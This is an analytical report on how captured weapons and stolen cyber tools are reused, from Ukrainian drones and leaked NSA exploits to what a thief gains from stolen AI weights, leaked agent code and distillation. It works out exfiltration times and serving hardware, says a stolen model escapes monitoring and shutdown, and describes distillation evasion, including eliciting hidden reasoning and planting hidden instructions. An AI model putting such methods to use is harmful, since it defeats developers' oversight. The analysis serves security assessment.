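Ukraine has reason to make its lost drones useless to whoever finds them. In 2025, *Forbes* published an article on malware in Ukrainian drones. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of it, the evidence was a video from the Russian side that had circulated on Reddit.

A Russian project that trains drone pilots gave more detail on its Telegram channel, which dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* relays. The project described three kinds of malware:

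- Code in the drone's "black box" burns out the USB port of any computer that a technician connects it to.
- An infected chip blocks every attempt to install new firmware.
- A hidden program does nothing until a Russian crew flies the drone, and then either takes over the controls or reports where the crew and its workshop are.

The second of these effects is easy to believe, because manufacturers can lock many of the small chips used in drones so that nobody can reprogram them. Software alone can rarely burn out a port, so that effect would more likely need an extra circuit that delivers too high a voltage. To report a location, the drone would need a working transmitter and a Ukrainian receiver within range.

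A video and a Telegram post are weak evidence, and they can't show how many drones carried such code. The people who posted them were warning their own side, which makes them more credible, but they may have blamed a virus for ordinary faults. The Donetsk laboratory was reporting hundreds of rebuilt drones a fortnight in 2026, so the malware, if it is real, has not stopped reuse. A workshop that wants only motors and frames can throw away an infected circuit board.

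The malware may still slow the work. The Telegram channel told technicians to disable the computer's other ports before inspecting each drone with a USB analyser. Those precautions take time even when a drone is clean, and a rumour of malware might be enough to make crews adopt them.

### How false signals send a drone off course

A drone that uses satellite navigation receives signals from several satellites. Each signal contains the satellite's position and the time the signal was sent. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and uses that to work out its distance from the satellite. It needs signals from at least four satellites to calculate its own position.

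These signals are very faint by the time they reach a drone. Jamming covers them with noise, so the receiver can no longer find its position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger imitations timed to match a different location, and the receiver treats them as genuine. If the false signals indicate that a drone is 20 km east of its route when it is actually on course, the autopilot steers west and the drone ends up about 20 km west of where it should be.

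An attacker can redirect a drone with false signals without capturing it or changing its software. The drone still runs its owner's program, much as a hijacked AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, can keep working for its owner while following someone else's instructions. The attacker gets less from this than from capturing the drone, because the effect normally ends once the drone flies out of range of the signals.

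In May 2026, Lithuania said Russia was using spoofing to send Ukrainian attack drones into NATO countries. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, reports that Lithuania has counted 36 spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three at the start of 2025. The transmitters have a range of 450 km.

The problem led to several incidents in the Baltic states that month. On May 7 a drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On May 19 a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down a drone, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia. The next day a drone sent people in Vilnius into shelters, closed the airport and emptied the Lithuanian parliament.

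The incursions and the heavy interference with satellite navigation around the Baltic are both well established. Spoofing likely caused at least some of the incursions, but this is harder to show for any particular drone. An investigator would need the drone's flight records to rule out jamming, damage or an ordinary fault.

Russia's intent to send the drones into NATO territory is only alleged. Livingstone notes that the interference rises when Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets, and Russia would do the same if it only wanted to protect its refineries and ports. A drone deflected on its way to a Russian port on the Baltic could easily come down in Estonia or Latvia without anyone choosing the spot. Steering it to a particular building would be much harder, because the attacker would have to track the drone and keep adjusting the false position it receives.

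Spoofing also fails against a drone that does not use satellite signals. The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine flies, estimates its movement from camera images of the ground below. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads design at the Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone organisation, said this lets it "ignore" Russian electronic warfare (Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ* (2026)). American engineers had raised a similar objection to Iran's claim that it spoofed the RQ-170.

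A drone that navigates and picks targets by itself gives an enemy fewer signals to falsify. But it has to carry its maps and trained software, so an enemy who recovers one can learn much more from it.

### What investigators found in the Molniya

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider reports that Russian operators had sent it towards the station, but software chose the target in the final stretch of the flight. The drone failed to get around a building and never reached that target. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites experts who believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

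The public account comes mainly from The New York Times, whose reporting DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) relays in detail. Wreckage from this Molniya and others that hit the city contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for running AI inside machines. The wreckage had no radio antenna, and the computer was unencrypted. Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that specified which objects to attack. The drone was most likely heading for the station's propane tanks.

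The missing antenna would prove little by itself, because drones could fly to preset coordinates long before they carried AI. But a drone that only did that would not need a Jetson. Ukrainian investigators had already found the same module in three other kinds of Russian weapon, but its purpose was clear from the readable code, not from the hardware alone.

These findings come from Ukrainian officials and a forensic team working for Ukraine, so they are not independent. They are consistent with Beskrestnov's report, three days before the strike, that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board had hit a Ukrainian facility. He is also Ukrainian, but he could not have known about the deaths that would draw attention to the subject.

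"Reading the code" may also have told the investigators less than the phrase suggests. A trained image recogniser is largely a file of numbers, and nobody can tell what it looks for just by reading them. The investigators presumably read the program around the recogniser, including its list of target types. To find out how well it recognised a propane tank, they would have to run it on pictures of propane tanks.

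Air-defence officials in Zaporizhzhia said the autonomous tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. They said they did not know why Russia had chosen these targets, and they could not find the reason in the software. A list of targets is still useful to a defender, who can cover the tanks or put up decoys. The terrain images could also help by showing which areas the drone was prepared to fly over.

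### The claim about the Hornet

Five months later, a Russian designer claimed to have gone further. The Hornet is made by Perennial Autonomy, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and financed. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes the drone as a nearly silent electric aircraft that can carry 4.5 kg of explosives and hit a target at 200 km/h. It can apparently pilot itself once it is over Russian-held territory.

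On December 6, 2026, TASS published an interview in which Kuzyakin said his centre had opened the Hornet's "brains". As Миронов (2026) reports in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, Kuzyakin said the engineers used neural networks to help break into the software. They then put the drone into what he called a cybernetic sleep, in which it flew simulated missions and found and destroyed simulated targets until the engineers understood how it worked. He said this also gave them access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian military used. According to Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026), the centre wanted to learn from the American designers' mistakes as well as their achievements.

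Drone makers routinely do something similar to the "sleep". They connect a flight computer to a simulator that supplies camera images and sensor readings, and the computer responds as if it were in the air. A captor could do this with a Hornet's computer if it still worked and the engineers could get past its protections and supply data in the right format. All of that is difficult but plausible.

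However, Kuzyakin designs weapons for one side of the war and was describing his own centre's success to his government's news agency. Neither Миронов nor Life.ru includes any code, recording or outside confirmation. It is also unclear whether the engineers extracted the trained recogniser as a file or only watched the original computer respond to a simulation.

His earlier remarks give the claim some support. In October he said that the Hornet contained no "smart AI", only preset navigation and object recognition (Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026)). He explained that the drone is programmed with its starting point, direction and flight distance. When it reaches a road marked on its map, it turns to follow it and begins searching for the types of object in its database. That level of detail suggests that somebody had studied the drone before December, though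 the Russians could have learned much of it by watching Hornets attack convoys.

The October and December accounts differ in tone but can both be true, because a drone can follow a preset route and still carry a trained recognition model worth stealing. Kuzyakin had a reason to make the Hornet sound less capable when he was reassuring Russian readers, and more capable once his centre had broken into it.

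Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, went further than Kuzyakin. He predicted that engineers could adapt the Hornet's machine vision for Russian weapons and spacecraft, and that the army could tune its jammers to the Hornet's frequencies (Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026)). Both predictions are hopes, and the one about jammers fits poorly with Kuzyakin's view that the Hornet doesn't need outside signals to navigate.

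### What changes when the drone carries a trained model

Once a captor has copied a drone's software, the airframe matters much less. An engineer with readable files could buy another Jetson Orin, run the software on it and supply it with recorded video. The Orin is a commercial product, and Russia got its modules through resale even though Nvidia does not sell them there.

Copying also makes testing much easier. Engineers can fly a captured drone only a limited number of times before they break it, and each flight needs a range, a crew and suitable weather. But they could show a copied recogniser millions of pictures of trucks under netting, trucks in odd colours and plywood decoys, and find out which ones it gets wrong, and the owner would have no way of knowing. Any weakness they found would affect every drone running the same version of the software.

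That advantage lasts only until the owner changes the software. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told The New York Times that the Russians were looking for their system's mistakes so they could fix them. A defender who studies the July version may therefore face a different one by autumn.

Using the copied software in the captor's own drones would be harder than testing it, because its makers adapted it to particular cameras and a particular autopilot and trained it to find the captor's equipment. Software trained to find Russian vehicles might need more training before it was much use to Russia, although both armies still use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Even a perfect copy would only give the captor the ability to find targets.

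The table sets these cases out by the same five facts as the copied drones.

| Drone and owner | What the other side had | What it did | Time taken | Compared with the original | Used against the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones (Ukraine) | About 1,500 per batch, by a Russian officer's account | Built 300–400 from the parts | 15 days per batch | Similar, on Russian frequencies | Yes |
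| Vampire (Ukraine) | More than 170, by a Russian technician's account | Repaired and flew them | About 18 months for all of them | The same drone with repairs | Yes |
| Long-range drones (Ukraine) | No drone, only false signals | Sent them off course, by Lithuania's account | During the flight | Unchanged | They came down in NATO countries |
| Molniya (Russia) | Wreckage with a readable computer | Read the terrain images and target code | Seven weeks at most | Nothing built | No known case |
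| Hornet (Ukraine) | A working computer, by Kuzyakin's account | Ran it in simulated flight | Not public | The same software, by his account | No known case |

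## What happened when stolen cyber weapons were reused?

A cyber weapon is a program for breaking into other people's computers. Like a set of model weights, it is a file, so anyone who copies it has a working weapon without having to build or repair anything. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) notes that moving such a weapon to another continent can be as simple as sending an email. Spies and criminals have reused several American cyber weapons, in one case four weeks after the weapon became public.

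Most of these weapons depend on an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in widely used software. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, an update that removes the flaw. A flaw the maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and an exploit for one is especially valuable because no patch exists.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some hacking tools and trying to auction others. The tools came from what security firms call the Equation Group, which is widely believed to be part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). On April 14, 2017, the Shadow Brokers gave away a large batch, including EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. A program that uses EternalBlue can spread from one computer to another by itself.

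Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on March 14, 31 days before the leak. The Shadow Brokers had published a list of their files in January that showed they had EternalBlue, which may be why the patch came first. When EternalBlue leaked, it no longer worked on fully updated Windows computers.

Many computers had not installed the patch. On May 12, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch, an attack called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread ransomware, which locks a computer and demands money to unlock it. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British inquiry into the attack's effects on the National Health Service (NHS). NotPetya, a more destructive attack, followed on June 27, 74 days after the leak and 105 days after the patch. It could also spread with stolen passwords,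 so patched computers could still be infected. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links NotPetya to Russia.

The Soviet Union took about 23 months to fly its copy of the B-29, and Iran took up to ten months to present its copy of the ScanEagle. WannaCry's makers were much faster because they only had to combine their ransomware with an exploit that already worked.

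Estimates of the damage differ widely. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the cost of each attack in the billions of dollars, while Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's in the hundreds of millions. Any total is rough, partly because some victims did not calculate their losses. The NHS, for example, had not done so when the National Audit Office published its report.

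The inquiry found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 trusts and locked them out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but had problems, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution or shared data with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, and none paid the ransom.

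The attackers had not singled out the NHS, and simple precautions would have protected it. On March 17 and again on April 28, NHS Digital, its technology body, had asked trusts to install the patch, but no one had a formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 and only needed the update. Others ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and some MRI scanners contained XP software that hospitals could not update themselves.

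WannaCry stopped locking computers that evening, after a security researcher found and activated a kill switch in the program. The NHS was partly lucky, because the attackers could have left the switch out.

### Tools captured from their targets

At least two groups were using versions of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers' big release. *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the American security firm Symantec, describes a group of the same name that other researchers link to China. On March 31, 2016, more than a year before the release, the group used a version of an NSA tool against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

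A target can capture a cyber weapon because the attacker has to send it there. Anyone recording traffic on the target's network may get a copy of what arrives, and a program that runs on the target's computer may leave files behind. An engineer can then study these and rebuild the tool. The Soviet Union reportedly copied the Sidewinder missile in much the same way, from one that failed to explode.

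Symantec thought Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from recorded network traffic, possibly from an NSA attack it had observed. Buckeye never used the software that NSA operators used to control the tools, which suggests that it had only some of them. Symantec could not rule out that Buckeye got the tools from a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider, but thought the technical evidence supported those explanations less well.

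The NSA exploit also needed a second flaw that revealed how the target's memory was arranged, and for this Buckeye used a zero-day that it had apparently found itself. By September 2016 the group had a better version that worked on more kinds of Windows computer. So Buckeye, at least, had the absorptive capacity that Gilli and Gilli think imitators of modern weapons usually lack.

Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". Symantec found no sign that the group had used them on targets in the United States.

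The second case is Jian. Itkin and Cohen, researchers at the Israeli security firm Check Point, identified it as a Chinese clone of an NSA exploit that dates from 2013 or earlier. Both versions let a program already on a Windows computer take full control of it. A time stamp in Jian suggests that APT31, a hacking group linked to China, had cloned the exploit by October 2014. Time stamps can be forged, but Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 after somebody caught Jian in use, so the group must have had the exploit before the April leak.

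Unlike Buckeye, APT31 seems to have had the NSA's actual files. Jian contains code for Windows 2000, although that version never had the flaw. Itkin and Cohen traced this to the NSA's original, which shared some of its code with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. Jian's developers also changed a numbering scheme in some places but not in others, and left a message in the code that describes the wrong kind of flaw. They apparently did not fully understand what they had copied, but Jian still worked. Mistakes like these could easily have caused an aircraft to crash.

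Itkin and Cohen suggest three ways that APT31 could have got the files:

- from an NSA attack on a Chinese target
- from a network in another country that both sides had broken into
- from the NSA's own systems

They also think the group probably used Jian against Americans, because the American defence firm Lockheed Martin reported it to Microsoft. This evidence is circumstantial, since Lockheed's security team could have found Jian elsewhere. If the group did use it against Americans, China turned a captured American cyber weapon against the United States, as the United States later did to Iran with LUCAS.

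A company that runs an AI model on its own servers does not expose the weights in this way. Customers send text and get text back, so someone who records all the traffic gets the model's answers but not its weights. The weights of a model inside a drone are much more exposed because they travel to the target with the weapon.

### The sale from inside Trenchant

Peter Williams, general manager of Trenchant, stole eight exploit components from his employer over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Trenchant is a part of the American defence company L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. According to Lawfare, Williams had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that on October 29, 2025 he pleaded guilty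 to stealing trade secrets, and that in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison. AI developers also risk insider theft, because some of their staff need access to the weights.

Prosecutors say Williams sold the components for up to $4 million, but Lawfare reports that he received $1.3 million. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million.

His contracts with the broker also included regular payments for "follow-on support". The buyer already had the files but was still willing to pay for help from someone who knew them. The Justice Department does not describe the help, but exploits often stop working when the software they attack changes. The Gillis point about tacit knowledge therefore applies, to some extent, to stolen software, at least when the buyer wants to keep it working.

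Little is publicly known about what happened to the eight components. In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, which it said had resold them to "at least one unauthorized user" (Nextgov, *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools*, 2026). The Justice Department has not said which exploits Williams sold, so outsiders can't easily match them to a particular attack.

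### Coruna

A week after the sanctions, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Coruna* (2026), which traces an iPhone hacking kit through three users. Some researchers suspect the kit is American. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group put it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals in China were using the complete kit on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency.

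The kit contains 23 exploits and works on iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023. All three groups used the same framework to break in. The Chinese criminals' version then installed a program that searched the phone for things like cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. An exploit does not depend on what its user does after getting in, so a new owner can repurpose it by changing the program it delivers.

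Rocky Cole of iVerify, a phone security firm, said in a webinar that an American origin for Coruna was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet," according to Nextgov. The notes in the code are in fluent English. Coruna also uses two flaws that hackers exploited in 2023, in a campaign Russia blamed on the NSA, but different teams can find the same flaw.

Williams was selling American exploits to a Russian broker in the years before a suspected Russian group used Coruna, but neither Google nor iVerify has shown that the kit includes anything he sold. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread.

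The table gives the same five facts about these weapons as about the drones.

| Weapon | What the new user had | What it did | Time taken | Compared with the original | Used against the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue (NSA) | A leaked copy | Spread WannaCry and NotPetya | 28 and 74 days after the leak | Same exploit, new purpose | Indiscriminate; badly disrupted the NHS |
| Buckeye's tools (NSA) | Possibly recorded traffic | Rebuilt them and added a zero-day | Not public | Partly rebuilt, later improved | No known case |
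| Jian (NSA) | The original files | Cloned the exploit | By October 2014, from an original of 2013 or earlier | Same exploit, with copying mistakes | Probably |
| Eight components (Trenchant) | Files from a manager, with support | Resold them | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Coruna (possibly American) | Parts, later the complete kit | Spied, then stole cryptocurrency | Three users within a year | Same exploits, different aims | No known case |

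### Is there a patch for stolen weights?

The owner of a stolen exploit has a remedy that the owner of a captured aircraft never had, because the exploit's owner can report the flaw to the software's maker, which can then issue a patch. The patch leaves the stolen file unchanged, but the exploit stops working on computers that install it. Every copy of the exploit becomes less useful, including the owner's, so an intelligence agency that reports a flaw gives up a weapon.

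A patch can't be made until somebody knows it is needed, and it protects only the people who install it. APT31 seems to have had its clone for more than two years before Microsoft fixed the flaw.

In January 2024, Apple fixed one of the main flaws that Coruna exploits, but criminals were still using the kit in November 2026. All of the flaws had patches by the time Google saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 web domains to an advertising operation that attacked iPhones with Coruna and similar kits, targeting people in over 47 countries between May and November.

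*An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another network that sold website visitors to criminals, including a group that used Coruna. Its websites received an estimated 135 million visits a month, but the researchers did not report how many phones were infected. An updated phone would have been safe from Coruna.

At the end of November, WhatsApp announced that it would require users with vulnerable iPhones to update iOS to keep using the app. It did not name the malware, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) gives Coruna and a similar kit as the likely reason. The announcement came nearly three years after Apple's January 2024 fix.

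Stolen model weights have no real equivalent of a patch. A model's ability to write software or plan an operation doesn't depend on a flaw that somebody else can repair. If the developer discovers a way to trick the model into helping with a crime, for example, it can retrain the model on its own servers, but this doesn't change the thief's copy. The stolen model will lose value as better ones appear, but it can still do everything it could do when it was stolen.

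If a thief used a stolen model to break into computers, the developer could give defenders some of the benefit of a patch by running its own copy on widely used software, finding many of the same flaws and having them fixed first. The thief could then use the model to look for others. Google raises a similar problem with Coruna, whose users have acquired techniques they can combine with newly discovered flaws. Stealing a model that can find flaws is closer to acquiring Trenchant's engineers than to acquiring the eight components that Williams sold.

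## What would a thief gain from stolen weights and agent software?

Anyone who stole the weights of a leading AI model could run it as soon as they had suitable chips, and the developer could not monitor its use or switch it off. The thief would not learn how to train the model's successor. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of this kind, so the evidence about what a thief would gain comes from leaks of smaller models, an accidental leak of agent software by the American AI company Anthropic, and Chinese companies' alleged copying of American models by training on their answers.

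### Moving the file and running it

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter and fits on a pocket-sized drive. One trillion is a round number used for illustration, because developers mostly don't publish the sizes of the leading closed models.

A terabyte of model weights takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, an ordinary home speed. At 10 gigabits a second, which is common inside a data centre, it takes about 13 minutes. A thief hiding the transfer in normal traffic might send only one megabit a second and would then need 93 days, which is why limits on outgoing data can be a useful defence. Rounding each one-byte weight to half a byte first would halve all these times, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

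To run the model, the thief has to fit the weights into the memory of AI chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,440 gigabytes, enough for one copy of the weights with 440 gigabytes left over. The older H100 has 80 gigabytes per chip, so one copy would need two eight-chip servers.

One copy of the model can serve many agents, because the server processes their requests together. Each agent needs some memory for the text it is working on, and the amount varies several-fold between model designs. If it is 5 gigabytes, the memory left after loading the model holds about 80 agents, allowing for some overhead. Running 5,000 agents would then take about 63 servers, or roughly 500 chips, and draw around a megawatt of power. Buying those servers might cost $30 million, which a state or a large company could afford, while a criminal group could rent one or two servers.

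The chips would also be fast enough. If each agent writes 30 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, 80 agents write 2,400 a second. In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that a server with eight older chips produced about 14,800 tokens a second while running a model with 671 billion parameters.

A server writing 2,400 tokens a second produces about 207 million tokens a day. Anthropic's Fable model cost $50 per million output tokens in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), so buying that much text would have cost about $10,000 a day. Renting the eight chips at, say, $4 an hour each would cost under $800 a day. A state would gain more from privacy than from these savings, which would hardly be reason enough to steal a model. No developer could read the state's requests or close its account. The model would still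 refuse harmful requests until somebody removed its safety training.

The thief also needs software to run the model. Free programs such as vLLM do this for most published models, but a closed model may have an unpublished design. The weights file shows how many blocks of numbers there are and how large each one is. A good engineer could work out much of the design from that, but not every calculation the model performs on those numbers. A thief who reached the weights could probably also take the code that runs them, since both have to be on the servers that answer customers.

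### Leaks of weights

The best-known leak is that of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta announced this family of language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, which made the weights available to anyone. Programmers soon had the smallest model running on laptops. In mid-March a group at Stanford University published Alpaca, having spent less than $600 to fine-tune that same model, which means training it further on a small amount of data, so that it followed instructions. Stanford had obtained its copy properly, but the method worked just as well on a leaked one. Meta tried to get copies taken down, then in July released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

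A second, smaller leak came in late January 2024, when an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral, a French company that sold access to its best models and kept their weights private. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed, but hobbyists converted it into a form they could fine-tune. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but did not demand the model's removal.

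In both cases the developer had already given the file to outsiders, so nobody had to break into a server. Neither model was the best of its day, and the people who got the weights mostly wanted to experiment. The leaks are good evidence that people can use leaked weights within days and that a developer can't get them back, but they show little about what a hostile state would do with a leading model.

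The lack of a confirmed theft since then is only mildly reassuring. As with a stolen exploit, the owner may not notice the theft, and a company that did notice would have reasons to keep quiet. The hackers who cloned the NSA's exploit seem to have had the files for more than six years before Itkin and Cohen published the evidence.

### The leak of Claude Code

A model needs an agent scaffold to do long tasks by itself. The scaffold is software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a popular programming scaffold that it sells.

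Anthropic normally distributes Claude Code in a compressed form that people can't easily read. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the version released on March 30 included a source map, a file that translates the compressed code back into the original. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that this file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found it and announced it on X. The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code.

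Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that it did not include the weights of Claude, the model behind the tool, and that an early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

Readers of the code could see how Claude Code chooses what to show the model, how its more than 40 tools work, and which finished features Anthropic had not yet released. This is useful to competitors because some of the product's ability comes from the scaffold rather than the model.

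People had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down. The company then sent more than 8,100 takedown requests, which it soon cut to just under a hundred, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. Its legal position was awkward because Claude had reportedly written about 90 percent of the code, and American courts don't grant copyright in work produced entirely by an AI.

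The most popular project to come out of the leak was Claw-Code. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, made it alone in one night, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite only the core of Claude Code's scaffold in another programming language. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a post on the legal blog IPKat, reports that Claw-Code reached 100,000 bookmarks and grew faster than any other project on the code-sharing site GitHub. That popularity doesn't prove that it works as well as Claude Code.

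Claw-Code contains no model. Users who follow the setup instructions in ultraworkers' *claw-code*, one version of the project, supply a key to Anthropic's paid service, so they remain Anthropic's customers. Someone with stolen weights could connect the same scaffold to them instead. A model may do somewhat worse in a scaffold that its developer did not train it to use, but the lack of a scaffold would hardly delay a thief for long.

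### Why training methods are a separate prize

Building the next model takes what RAND, an American research organisation, calls algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They include model designs, ways of cleaning training data, and methods for training a finished model to follow instructions. They also include scaffolds, so Anthropic leaked some insights when it leaked its code.

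Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen research insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made all their later models far more useful.

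About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that average rate, a developer who obtained a year's worth of a rival's methods could match its own earlier results with about a third of the computing power. Someone who holds the weights can work out a few of the methods by studying the weights, but they contain no record of how the developer prepared its data or which experiments failed.

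Insights are also much harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but researchers have to discuss their methods to do their jobs, so the methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The 20 experts RAND consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. The attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

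The Gillis argue that tacit knowledge protects a weapon's owner. Their argument applies less well to a clever training trick. The trick may be as unwritten as a factory engineer's feel for a part, but a competent researcher can understand it from a sentence. The argument fits a complete training process better, because that can run to tens of thousands of lines of code and needs people who know how to use it.

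Stolen training methods are worth little without chips, data and engineers, so a criminal group would generally prefer weights. A large AI company that already trains its own models might well prefer the methods, but it could hire people who know them instead of stealing them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that stopping the most capable states from getting insights would require measures such as banning remote work, restricting travel and housing researchers on site. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether such measures would be worthwhile, and most researchers would presumably strongly dislike them.

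### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a copier sends a leading model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is the AI counterpart of building the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, except that the copier never holds the original. The copier still needs a capable model to start from, chips for the training and staff who can do it.

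On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of doing this without permission. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusations:

- DeepSeek ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024.
- Moonshot AI began in mid-2025 to train its Kimi models on answers from GPT and Claude, which it collected by the million.
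- Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax collected written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning, and tried to plant hidden instructions in Claude Code.
- StepFun took reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

The agencies also alleged that the companies got access by opening fraudulent accounts and sending requests through resellers that removed identifying details, and that their systems automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one. American developers usually hide a model's full reasoning, so the companies allegedly asked models to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind their earlier answers.

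These accusations are detailed, but most of the evidence is in records that American companies and agencies hold and outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic has explained more than most about how it identified the people behind a campaign. It wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that it traced one campaign to MiniMax through technical details of the requests and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore keep its copy up to date, unlike a thief with one old file.

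Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June 10 letter to American senators. It said operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might have, so a provider would have to notice patterns across many accounts to detect this.

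Using a reseller proves little by itself. As Lawfare points out, the Chinese market in access to American models also serves students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, because American companies don't sell to them directly. Investigators have to show who bought the models' answers and how the buyers used them.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, but the Chinese government rejected the accusations. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength." Chen and Li (2026), in the state-owned Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use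 too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model it released in July 2026. But Moonshot publishes that model for others to use, whereas the accusations concern fake accounts and broken terms of service. Intelligence Community News notes in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* that the American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. The agencies were cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness."

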